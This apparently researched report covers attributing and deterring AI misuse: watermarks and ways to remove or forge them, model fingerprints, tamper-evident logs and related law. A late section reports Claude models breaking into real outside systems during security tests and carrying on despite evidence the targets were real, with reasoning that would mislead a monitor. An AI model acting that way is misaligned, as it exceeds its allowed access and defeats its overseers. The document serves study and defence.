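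Baliga and colleagues oppose a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible for an attack, and as threats deter more real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false. They would aim any extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they have a lot to lose, even if others attack more often.

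An AI provider could apply the same principle by announcing that it will report users to the police when its logs clearly show a serious crime, but will only restrict their accounts when the evidence is ambiguous. However, the option of a mild penalty can also weaken deterrence. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always reduces attacks, while adding a weaker one can increase them, because the defender may use it when it would otherwise have retaliated more severely. Similarly, a provider that can quietly ban an account might be slower to call the police. The result on destructive weapons doesn't account for some serious harms, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

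### Claiming to be strong

Governments often say they can retaliate but keep their cyber weapons secret, because a victim who knows which flaw a weapon exploits can repair it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, ask whether such unverifiable claims can deter anyone. Their model has one attacker and one defender, who is either strong or weak and can freely claim to be either. The defender then gets imperfect evidence of whether an attack has happened.

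In this model, attackers can't rely on the defender to always tell the truth, because if they believed every claim, the defender would sometimes do better by lying, for example by pretending to be strong. But claims can still convey some information. In one type of equilibrium, a strong defender always says it is strong, while a weak one sometimes bluffs and sometimes admits it is weak. In a numerical example, the overall probability of attack is 71.5% in this equilibrium, compared with 77.2% when claims convey no information.

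The reduction comes entirely from the admissions of weakness. Under Welburn and colleagues' formulas, the probability of attack in this example is about 87% after the defender claims to be strong and 41% after it admits weakness. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only when the evidence suggests an attack, so the attacker can lower its risk of retaliation by holding back, whereas it gains little by holding back against a defender that claims strength and retaliates whatever the evidence shows.

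In a different example, the defender benefits from more attacks. Signalling raises the probability of attack from 26.0% to 72.9%, but the defender's average payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249, because it retaliates against an innocent party less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The result relies on a generous assumption that a correct retaliation makes up for 70% to 90% of the damage. A fraud victim rarely recovers that much from the scammer's arrest, so the result has little bearing on most AI misuse.

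Even with signalling, some attacks remain. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false and the defender would have no reason to retaliate, which would make attacking safe again.

Costly signals may deter attackers better than talk. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender that commits in advance to how much it will spend on showing its resolve but remains free to fight or back down. Such a commitment can make the defender better off and war less likely. It could be a law, a plan or an automated algorithm.

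### Attribution between states

How much of this matters in practice depends on how often governments can identify an attacker. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators reduce their uncertainty step by step, and can often explain how intruders got into a network with more confidence than who sent them or why. The results depend on the time and resources available and on the attacker's skill. They also depend on politics, because governments decide how much to spend on an investigation and when the evidence is good enough to act on.

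Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic about identifying attackers, partly because a single mistake can be enough to expose one. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post that gave an email address containing his real name. But they warn that attackers may stop fearing identification if those whom governments identify face no consequences.

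Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* that large attacks are easier to attribute and deter than small ones. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, gives two reasons why severity matters: the victim is more determined to punish a damaging attack, and fewer actors are capable of one. Stuxnet illustrates the second reason, because its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant it targeted and probably centrifuges to test the worm on. Rid and Buchanan think that few governments, and no other groups, could have managed this. AI may weaken this kind of evidence, because a sophisticated attack will have more plausible suspects if AI gives small groups skills that used to require a government.

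Blagden also distinguishes technical attribution, which traces the attack itself, from strategic attribution, which identifies whose interests the attack serves. An attacker that wants to change a victim's behaviour has to reveal the change it wants, even if it hides its identity. Blagden argues that the victim can then threaten those interests without knowing exactly who attacked. If a NATO country attacked Russia anonymously, for example, Russia could retaliate against something that all NATO members value.

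Blagden acknowledges that this could hurt innocent people and cause political blowback. Welburn and colleagues' model also shows that a country has little reason not to attack if it expects nearly the same punishment either way. Threatening a whole alliance therefore works only if each member believes that its own restraint will make a difference. The method is also less useful against spies and thieves, who don't need to make demands.

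A victim who identifies the attacker may still not know how to respond. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* points out that cyberattacks often cause harm indirectly and serve several purposes, so the victim may not know how much of the damage the attacker intended. This makes it hard to punish the attacker quickly and proportionately.

Nye accepts that attribution is often good enough to support threats of punishment, but he relies on it less than the others do because he also counts on denial, entanglement and norms. He thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading, because governments try to prevent every nuclear attack but expect some cyberattacks to succeed, as they do with ordinary crime. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, also by Nye, warns that denial has limits against states, because a major intelligence agency can get through most defences given enough time.

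It is hard to judge from experience who is right, because successful deterrence produces no attack to study. Blagden points out that North Korea hacked Sony and Iran attacked the Sands casino despite America's greater power. But he thinks deterrence may explain why major powers haven't used their most destructive cyber weapons on each other. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, still describe the effectiveness of cyber deterrence as contested.

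The table applies these positions to people and governments that misuse AI. The entries are inferences, because the original arguments are about cyberattacks in general.

| Position | Anonymous AI users | States that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baliga and colleagues: suspicion of one attacker protects the others | Many scammers using the same open-weight model make each one harder to single out | A state has reason to use a model or tools that people associate with a rival |
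| Rid and Buchanan: attribution depends on effort and political stakes | Police will rarely investigate a small fraud thoroughly, though careless users may still expose themselves | A damaging attack will attract a large investigation, but a government may choose not to act on the result |
| Lindsay: large attacks are easier to attribute and deter | Small harms need prevention, because the threat of punishment is weak | Threats may discourage destructive attacks but not routine spying or propaganda |
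| Blagden: an attacker's aims reveal interests that others can threaten | Of little use against scammers, who all want money | Useful when a campaign makes political demands, but rivals could fake the demands |
| Nye: denial, entanglement and norms can work without a name | Refusals, filters and account limits matter most | Trade ties and reputation may restrain a state whose hackers can get past the safeguards |

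The Stimson Center (2025), a US think tank, argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, because companies can help identify attackers but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically.

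## Tests of watermarks and content labels

Watermarks and provenance metadata mainly help with the second step of the attribution chain, tracing an output to a model. Since August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark what their systems produce, and the largest companies have started to watermark text as well as images. What a mark can prove depends on how the company adds it.

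### Counting green words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes how the program picks the token.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed the best-known early watermarking scheme in 2023. Before choosing each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary in half. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it. The program then raises the odds of choosing tokens from one half, called the "green list". Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the green list at each step of the text and counts the green tokens.

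Common settings make each green token about seven times as likely relative to the others. If a model gives "overcast" and "grey" equal chances and only "overcast" is green, the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. The watermark has almost no effect when only one word is correct. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

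Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 of them should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 140, the result is

z = (140 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 5.7

If the tokens behave like independent coin flips, a green-token count this high would occur by chance in about one in 100 million texts. A 50-token message with the same share of green tokens has a z-score of only 2.8, which would occur by chance in about one in 300 texts.

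Editing weakens the signal quickly. Each replaced word spoils two checks, its own and the next word's, because it also determines the next green list. If someone replaces a quarter of the words, only 56% of the checks stay intact, and z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2. A test that allows one false alarm in 100 (z above 2.3) would still flag the text, but one that allows one in 10,000 (z above 3.7) would not.

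The green list distorts the model's choices, so providers now use methods that leave the odds of each word unchanged on average. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It uses a key and the last few words to generate the numbers that would ordinarily come from a random-number generator. A word such as "overcast" still comes up as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game feels the same, but an observer who knows pi can recognise the moves afterwards.

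### Images and signed metadata

Images have more room for a hidden signal than text does. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, describes two approaches. In one, a machine-learning model hides a pattern in the finished picture and a second model looks for it. In the other, called Tree-Ring, the provider hides a pattern in the random static that many image generators gradually turn into a picture, and the detector runs that process backwards to recover the pattern. Cropping, blurring or rotating the picture does not easily destroy a Tree-Ring mark, but the detector needs access to the image model.

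Most large companies sign their provenance metadata under a standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024, and Anthropic attaches it to image files that Claude makes or processes. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the signer's secret key, so signed metadata is much stronger evidence than a statistical pattern. But it is also much easier to lose, and CyberInsider points out that taking a screenshot, converting the format or re-saving the file can remove it.

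### AI, provider or user

A mark could support three claims: that AI made something, that a particular provider's AI made it, or that a particular user did. The table shows what a positive result supports.

| Mark | Did AI make or edit it? | Whose AI? | Which user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label, such as the ghost icon on Snapchat's AI images | Yes, but anyone can crop or copy it | Sometimes | No |
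| Claude's text watermark | Probably | Anthropic's | No |
| OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain | Probably | OpenAI's | No |
| C2PA note on a file from Claude | Yes | Anthropic's | No |
| Watermark with a separate key for each account (experiments only) | Probably | The provider's | Yes |

A negative result from a watermark detector proves very little, because the text may come from another company's model or may be too short for the watermark to be detected. Each provider can detect only its own watermark, so a bank or school would have to try one detector after another.

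The marks on Claude's and OpenAI's text can't identify a user by themselves, but the police could ask the provider to search its logs for the text.

### How well detection works

OpenAI tested textGrain with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). It did worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. In a test of editing, it caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

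The French company Mistral reported better results in December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, ten times stricter than OpenAI's target. The two results aren't directly comparable, because detection depends heavily on the length and subject of the texts.

Rewriting by another AI model is a harder test than swapping words. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) used SynthID-Text to watermark a small Google model's answers to five prompts, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each answer. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. Five prompts are too few for a reliable error rate. The four originals passed narrowly, scoring between 0.520 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so a different model or longer answers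 might have done better. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's view that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, while a complete rewrite will.

Image watermarks have been hard to protect too. Srinivasan reports that researchers at Duke University fooled machine-learning detectors by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Position*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite proofs that no watermark can be guaranteed to survive an attacker, even one with limited computing power, unless the provider accepts worse outputs.

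### False accusations

A small error rate produces many errors when people test enough documents. A detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written documents will flag 1,000 if it checks ten million. At OpenAI's 1% target, it would flag 100,000.

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how common the offence is. Suppose schools check ten million essays, of which 100,000 carry a watermark, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 80,000 essays and wrongly flag 99,000, so most of the accused students will be innocent. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false accusations, but the detector would also miss more of the edited AI essays.

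A correct detection can also lead to an unfair accusation. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy up their drafts. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) recounts that among the reasons OpenAI gave for not releasing an earlier text watermark were concerns about false alarms and about stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language.

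### Forged marks

Published false-alarm rates cover accidents but not forgery, where someone deliberately puts a provider's mark on text or images that its model didn't make. Aremu and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which attackers queried a model to work out its text watermark's rules approximately, and could then fake or remove the mark. In 2025 Müller and colleagues forged some image watermarks without access to the image generator's inner workings.

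The damage from a forgery depends on how people use the mark. If a website uses it to label pictures, a forged mark makes a genuine photograph look artificial. This can be serious, for example when the photograph shows a crime, but no one gets blamed for making the picture. If investigators use the mark to decide whom to punish, a forger can get an innocent person or company punished, much as a state can by planting evidence against a rival. Successful forgeries also help the guilty, who can claim that someone forged the mark on their work.

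Srinivasan expects people to try removing marks much more often than forging them, and thinks forgery would matter mainly if courts used marks to decide which company was liable. That is a reasonable guess about scammers and students, who want to avoid detection. It applies less to intelligence agencies, which have planted false evidence before.

Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to misuse. A watermark robust enough to survive a few edits may also survive edits that reverse the meaning of a sentence. The company's watermark would then appear on a claim its model did not generate.

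Liu and colleagues explain that attackers can use a public detector to check their attempts to remove or forge a watermark, while a restricted detector requires someone to decide who may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, so a fraud victim would have to go through one of them.

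### The ideal ledger

It is hard to measure how often a detector is wrong without first defining the right answer. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) defines it using an imaginary ledger that permanently records every prompt a provider has received and every response its model has given. A fixed rule then determines whether a text belongs to the provider. The simplest rule accepts only exact extracts from the recorded responses, while a looser rule also accepts extracts with some edits.

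A false positive is a text that the detector attributes to the provider but the ledger and rule do not. A false negative is the reverse. Song and Shahabi call a watermark "faithful" if every attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of finding a text on which the detector and the ledger disagree, even after using the model and the detector many times.

This standard is stricter than the usual one, which requires a detector not to flag text whose author had no contact with the watermark. Few authors can now meet that condition, since so many people read, quote and edit AI text. The ledger also makes forgery easy to define, as a false positive produced on purpose. Song and Shahabi think a watermark could resist forgery even by people who know how the detector works, but no existing scheme does.

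They use the ledger as a standard for judging watermarks and don't expect anyone to build a perfect one. A real ledger would be a complete log of everyone's conversations with the model. A watermark lets a provider approximate the ledger's results without keeping the conversations, which is better for privacy as long as the mark doesn't identify users.

### Watermarks that identify users

Aremu and colleagues tested how reliably users can be identified when each account has its own watermark key. They tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, generating outputs with up to 16 keys for each watermark and having a detector choose the key that best fitted each output. The detector chose the right key for at least 96% of outputs, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each key.

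With a million accounts instead of sixteen, a 1% false-alarm rate per key would make an unrelated text match about 10,000 accounts. To keep the overall risk of a false match to one in 10,000, each key would need a false-alarm rate of one in ten billion, or a z of about 6.4. But in the green-list scheme, an unedited text with 70% green tokens reaches that z at about 250 tokens, only slightly more than in the earlier example. The main obstacle to identifying users who copy text without changes is therefore the provider's choice of policy.

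Aremu and colleagues warn that an authority could obtain the detector and the list of keys for one investigation, keep them, and then recognise everything the same accounts publish later, including anonymous articles on other websites. They want rules on who may trace outputs to accounts, for what purpose and for how long.

Outsiders may be able to trace some watermarked content to an account without any keys. In a second experiment, Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 texts from each of 16 accounts, all with green-list watermarks. It identified the account behind a new text 73% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. For images with Tree-Ring watermarks, accuracy was 91%. Accuracy fell almost to chance when all the accounts shared one key or when there was no watermark, so the classifier was relying on differences between the accounts' watermarks.

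Someone could use this method to link an anonymous article to a company that publishes AI-assisted text under its own name. It would rarely work on private individuals, because few have published thousands of texts, and Aremu and colleagues didn't test whether it still works after a text is edited. Providers could reduce the risk by sharing keys among groups of users or changing them regularly, but both measures would also make it harder to trace an offender. Today's single-key watermarks keep users anonymous, so they can't by themselves be used to threaten a particular user with punishment.

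### Open-weight models

Most text watermarks come from the program that picks the model's tokens, not from the model's weights. People who download an open-weight model run that program themselves and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have proposed building watermarks into the weights, but users can retrain the weights.

Liu and colleagues argue that the same problem discourages providers from watermarking, since users who dislike the mark can switch to a competitor or run a model on their own computer. Search Engine Journal reports that in an earlier OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks. The new European rules have reduced the risk of losing users to competitors, because Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the part of the EU's code of practice that covers marking. But the rules don't stop a criminal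 from running an open-weight model on their own computer.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use these systems to publish deepfakes, or text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must label them visibly. The labelling duty doesn't apply to text that a person has genuinely reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that a grammar check isn't enough to qualify for this exception.

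These duties began on August 2, 2026, and providers of older systems had until December 2 to add their marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for unmarked output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with the main providers because watermarks can harm the quality of very short texts. Many scam messages are shorter than that threshold.

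The European rules are meant to help people recognise AI content. They don't require marks to identify users, and the code limits who may use detection services and how long they may keep data.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio from large providers but not text. It distinguishes "manifest" disclosures, which people can see, from "latent" ones hidden in the file. A latent disclosure must name the provider, carry a unique identifier and, as far as technically feasible, be permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove. Nemecek and colleagues object that neither California nor the EU specifies how much editing a mark has to survive, so a company can use a weak mark and still claim to comply. The California law mainly informs viewers, and it restricts the collection and sharing of personal data from provenance records. But a provider that kept matching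 logs could use the identifier to find an account.

China's rules do more to help the authorities find authors. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden labels name the provider and give the content a reference number. Social networks must look for them and warn viewers. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. China's earlier rules on deepfakes and similar services also require providers to verify their users' identities. A Chinese investigator may therefore be able to trace a file to a provider and then to a named person, if the offender used a service that follows the rules and left the metadata in place.

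### Catching the careless

Defenders of watermarking accept most of these weaknesses. Srinivasan argues that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that detectors can still recognise most content from popular models. Many offenders won't bother to rewrite what they copy, or won't know that it is watermarked. Srinivasan expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

OpenAI's figures can be used to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a watermark is the only way to trace a scam to a model, and the other steps in the attribution chain have the same invented probabilities as before. With a 92% detection rate, a scammer who copies a long text unchanged has a 3.9% chance of punishment. Replacing a quarter of the words lowers that to 0.7%. If punishment would cost the scammer $100,000, neither risk outweighs a $5,000 gain, but the police would have far more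 chances to catch a scammer who leaves the text unchanged.

Investigators can also combine short messages and test them together. Twenty unedited 50-token messages from one scammer contain 1,000 tokens, and if 70% of those are green, z is about 12.6. The combined messages could therefore be strong evidence even if the watermark is too weak to prove anything about a single message.

Watermarks are most useful when the suspect is already known. Liu and colleagues describe a method for conferences that forbid reviewers to have AI write their reviews. The organisers hide an instruction in each paper they send out, and if a reviewer gives the paper to an AI model, the instruction causes the model to leave a detectable pattern in the review. A reviewer could avoid this by finding and deleting the instruction, but anyone who missed it would submit a marked review under their own name. The organisers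 could then question the reviewer and, if the evidence held up, impose a reviewing ban without involving an AI company or the police.

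## Tests of model fingerprints, logs and audit trails

Investigators can look for fingerprints even in models whose provider added no watermark. They use these fingerprints to find out which model a website or app runs on, and to show that someone built a model from another company's model.

### Recognising the model behind a service

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, when asked, answered that it was GPT-4. The paper's method, also called LLMmap, sends a service up to eight questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever instructions the service has given it. A classifier then compares the answers with those of known models. It identified the correct model version, out of 42, more than 95% of the time.

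LLMmap did much worse in a later test by Li, Zhang and Meng (*AdaptPrint*, 2026). They gave 12 models the kind of instructions that businesses write for shopping or medical assistants, and had each method pick the model from a list of 27. LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time, and 57.4% when the list had only 12 models and the reference answers were collected under similar business instructions.

Li and colleagues' method, AdaptPrint, identified the correct model 80.6% of the time on the longer list. It sends the service an ordinary question about the service's subject, gives the beginning of the answer to each candidate model to continue, and checks which continuation is closest to the rest of the service's answer. It is also harder to block than LLMmap, since a filter against manipulative prompts flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of AdaptPrint's. But it is wrong about one time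 in five, so an investigator can only treat its result as a lead.

Fingerprint tests have already uncovered apparent fraud. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They tested 24 models from three resellers, and 11 failed the fingerprint test. The resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own version. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a claim about a model's identity, not as proof.

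Published accuracy figures may also be too optimistic. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method that recognises models by how many tokens they count in a prompt. The method made no mistakes on the models used to develop it. On models held back for a final test, it could make a judgement in only half of the cases, and in those cases it recognised half of the related pairs.

### Proving that a model came from another

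Investigators get much better results if they can read a model's weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of two models' weights, using measures such as how widely the numbers vary from layer to layer. In tests on 13 public models whose makers had documented the parent model, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

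The fingerprint also survived a lot of further training. One of the 13 was Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tried a different fingerprint on models further trained on either children's stories or computer code. This fingerprint identified the parent model in both cases, while rival methods mostly responded to how similar the training texts were.

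A test that raises no false alarms in 107 comparisons could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%, which matters because Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models. A false accusation can also harm the accused. In 2025 an anonymous group suggested that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation from another.

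A match doesn't show who copied whom. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that their test shows only that two models share an ancestor. On small models, it separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly, even after the researchers had rearranged the weights in ways that leave a model's behaviour unchanged but make simpler tests unreliable.

Comparing weights can't detect distillation from scratch, because a new model trained on another model's outputs inherits none of its weights. If the copier starts from an existing model, a fingerprint can identify that starting model. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined five models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The method ranked the true starting model first for one of the five and second for the other four.

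If a company keeps a copied model on its own servers, investigators can see only its answers. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a question and checks whether two models' answers change in the same way. The paper tests this on a collection of 149 models, which includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of well-known ones, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SetPrint recognised 40% of the derived models and LLMmap, which also uses only answers, recognised 25%. A method that examines the model's internals recognised 63%. A company that hides a copied model's weights would therefore usually escape the tests that use only answers.

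### What a provider's log can't show

Fingerprints can identify a model, but investigators need the provider's log to identify the person who used it. The log typically holds the account, the time, the internet address, the request, the model's answer and, for an agent, the tools it used. A provider can also use its log to find misuse that no victim has reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months, from scams to surveillance.

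Each provider's logs cover only the use of its own models. If a scammer writes his messages with ChatGPT and translates them with Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic each have only part of the record. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has a record of it. The account in a log may also mislead investigators, because it may be stolen or registered under a false name.

Resellers widen the gap. They buy access with their own accounts and pass on their customers' requests, so the provider's log records the reseller, and an investigator needs the reseller's records to identify the customer. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 hid who ran them, and four have since closed. The customers in their study were academics, who had used the services for 187 papers, but a scammer could buy access the same way.

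### A hash chain with three entries

A log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, but a hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Any change to the text produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code.

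| Entry | What it records | Code of the previous entry | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00: Account 17 asks for a picture of a passport | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:01: The model draws the picture | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | 10:30: An employee closes account 17 | b902 | 41fd |

If the company later changes entry 2 to "The model refuses", that entry's code becomes, say, d3a8. Entry 3 still contains b902, so anyone who checks the chain will notice. The company could also recalculate the codes of entries 2 and 3, but the chain would then no longer end in 41fd. An auditor who received 41fd that morning would know that the log had changed.

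The chain therefore proves that the three entries and their order have not changed since the auditor received the final code. If no outsider has that code, the company can rewrite the whole chain. The chain also does not prove that the entries were true or complete to begin with. The company could have written "The model refuses" at 10:01, or left out a second request, and the codes would still match. The chain does not show who was using account 17 either.

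### Marking what an agent does

Someone who passes on a log can remove its codes and signatures. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that offers another company's agent as its own and can edit all the records. The log records actions such as a search or a booking but loses most of the model's exact words, so a text watermark wouldn't help, and TRACE puts the watermark in the actions instead.

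The method uses two marks. In the first, a secret key influences which action the agent picks when several are reasonable, without changing the odds of each action on average. In the second, the key determines whether the agent leaves one or two records after each decision. The extra record only repeats something the agent already knew.

Deleting records disturbs the count but leaves most of the choices recognisable. After Gao and colleagues deleted 70% of the records of what the agent observed, the z-score for the choices fell from 11.3 to 4.1, which is still strong evidence. Rewriting the records spoils the choices but doesn't affect the count. When another AI model rewrote the actions in the log, the z-score for the count stayed at 14.3, however much the model rewrote. Heavy deletion and rewriting together defeated both marks, but would also leave the reseller with a badly damaged log.

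TRACE needs many decisions, and a step with only one sensible option can't carry the choice mark. An unmarked log has at most an even chance of matching the count at each decision, so 30 matches in a row would happen by accident about once in a billion logs. But in one of the two sets of test tasks, the agent made only about 1.4 usable decisions per task. An investigator would need the records of more than 20 such tasks to get 30 decisions, so one short, harmful task would rarely be enough.

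*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for tampering in the records of agents that write software. The system hides one of 64 labels in the way the agent reads files, and adds harmless extra actions that depend on what the agent did just before. If someone edits the record, the extra actions no longer match the actions before them. The researchers recovered the right label from all 27 batches of records and detected at least 95.5% of single edits. The agents solved about as many programming problems as they did without the system.

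The label identifies an installation of the agent, not a legal identity. Whoever holds the secret key can forge any label, so the system can't settle a dispute between a company and an outsider who distrusts it. The system also doesn't protect the full text of the agent's commands, and a software failure can set off the same alarm as an edit. Zeng and colleagues recommend hash chains and signatures wherever people can preserve and check them.

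### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes identifiers that would tell a website or another agent which agent it is dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an identifier could lead to an accountable owner. The user and the agent each have a digital credential, and a signed statement links the two and specifies what the user has allowed the agent to do. A shop can check this statement before accepting an order from the agent. If the agent does damage, the shop already knows whom to hold responsible, whereas the protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?* has to identify the owner from traces of the attack.

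An attacker has no reason to attach an identifier to his agent, so the scheme would restrain him only if websites blocked agents without one, which would be deterrence by denial. Even then, an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may pass for a human visitor. Stolen and fake accounts would also remain a problem, because the link to an owner is only as reliable as the identity check behind the credential.

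### Four break-ins found months later

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

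The search had missed some records. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

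The records established which models were involved, what they did and to whom, and helped explain how the incidents could happen. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although the instructions told the model it had none.

The models' motives were harder to establish. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than failures of the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on even when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the targets were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Written reasoning can also mislead monitoring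 software. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as simulated.

Attribution was unusually easy here because Anthropic had run the models itself and held all the logs. Even so, the investigation began only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

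### What the law requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also show who checked the results. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

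An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so the rule doesn't require its provider to keep a scammer's conversations. The rule also doesn't cover tests like Anthropic's, and even if it did, six months would have been too short to keep records of the January incident until August. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities.

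US state laws also concentrate on incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that dangerously deceive their developers, so break-ins like the four at Anthropic might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires companies to keep users' conversations.

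### Users and developers

Logs are more likely to deter an employee on a company account than a professional scammer, who can go through a reseller or switch to an open-weight model. If more users feared the logs, some would probably switch to open-weight models too, and providers would see less of what those users do.

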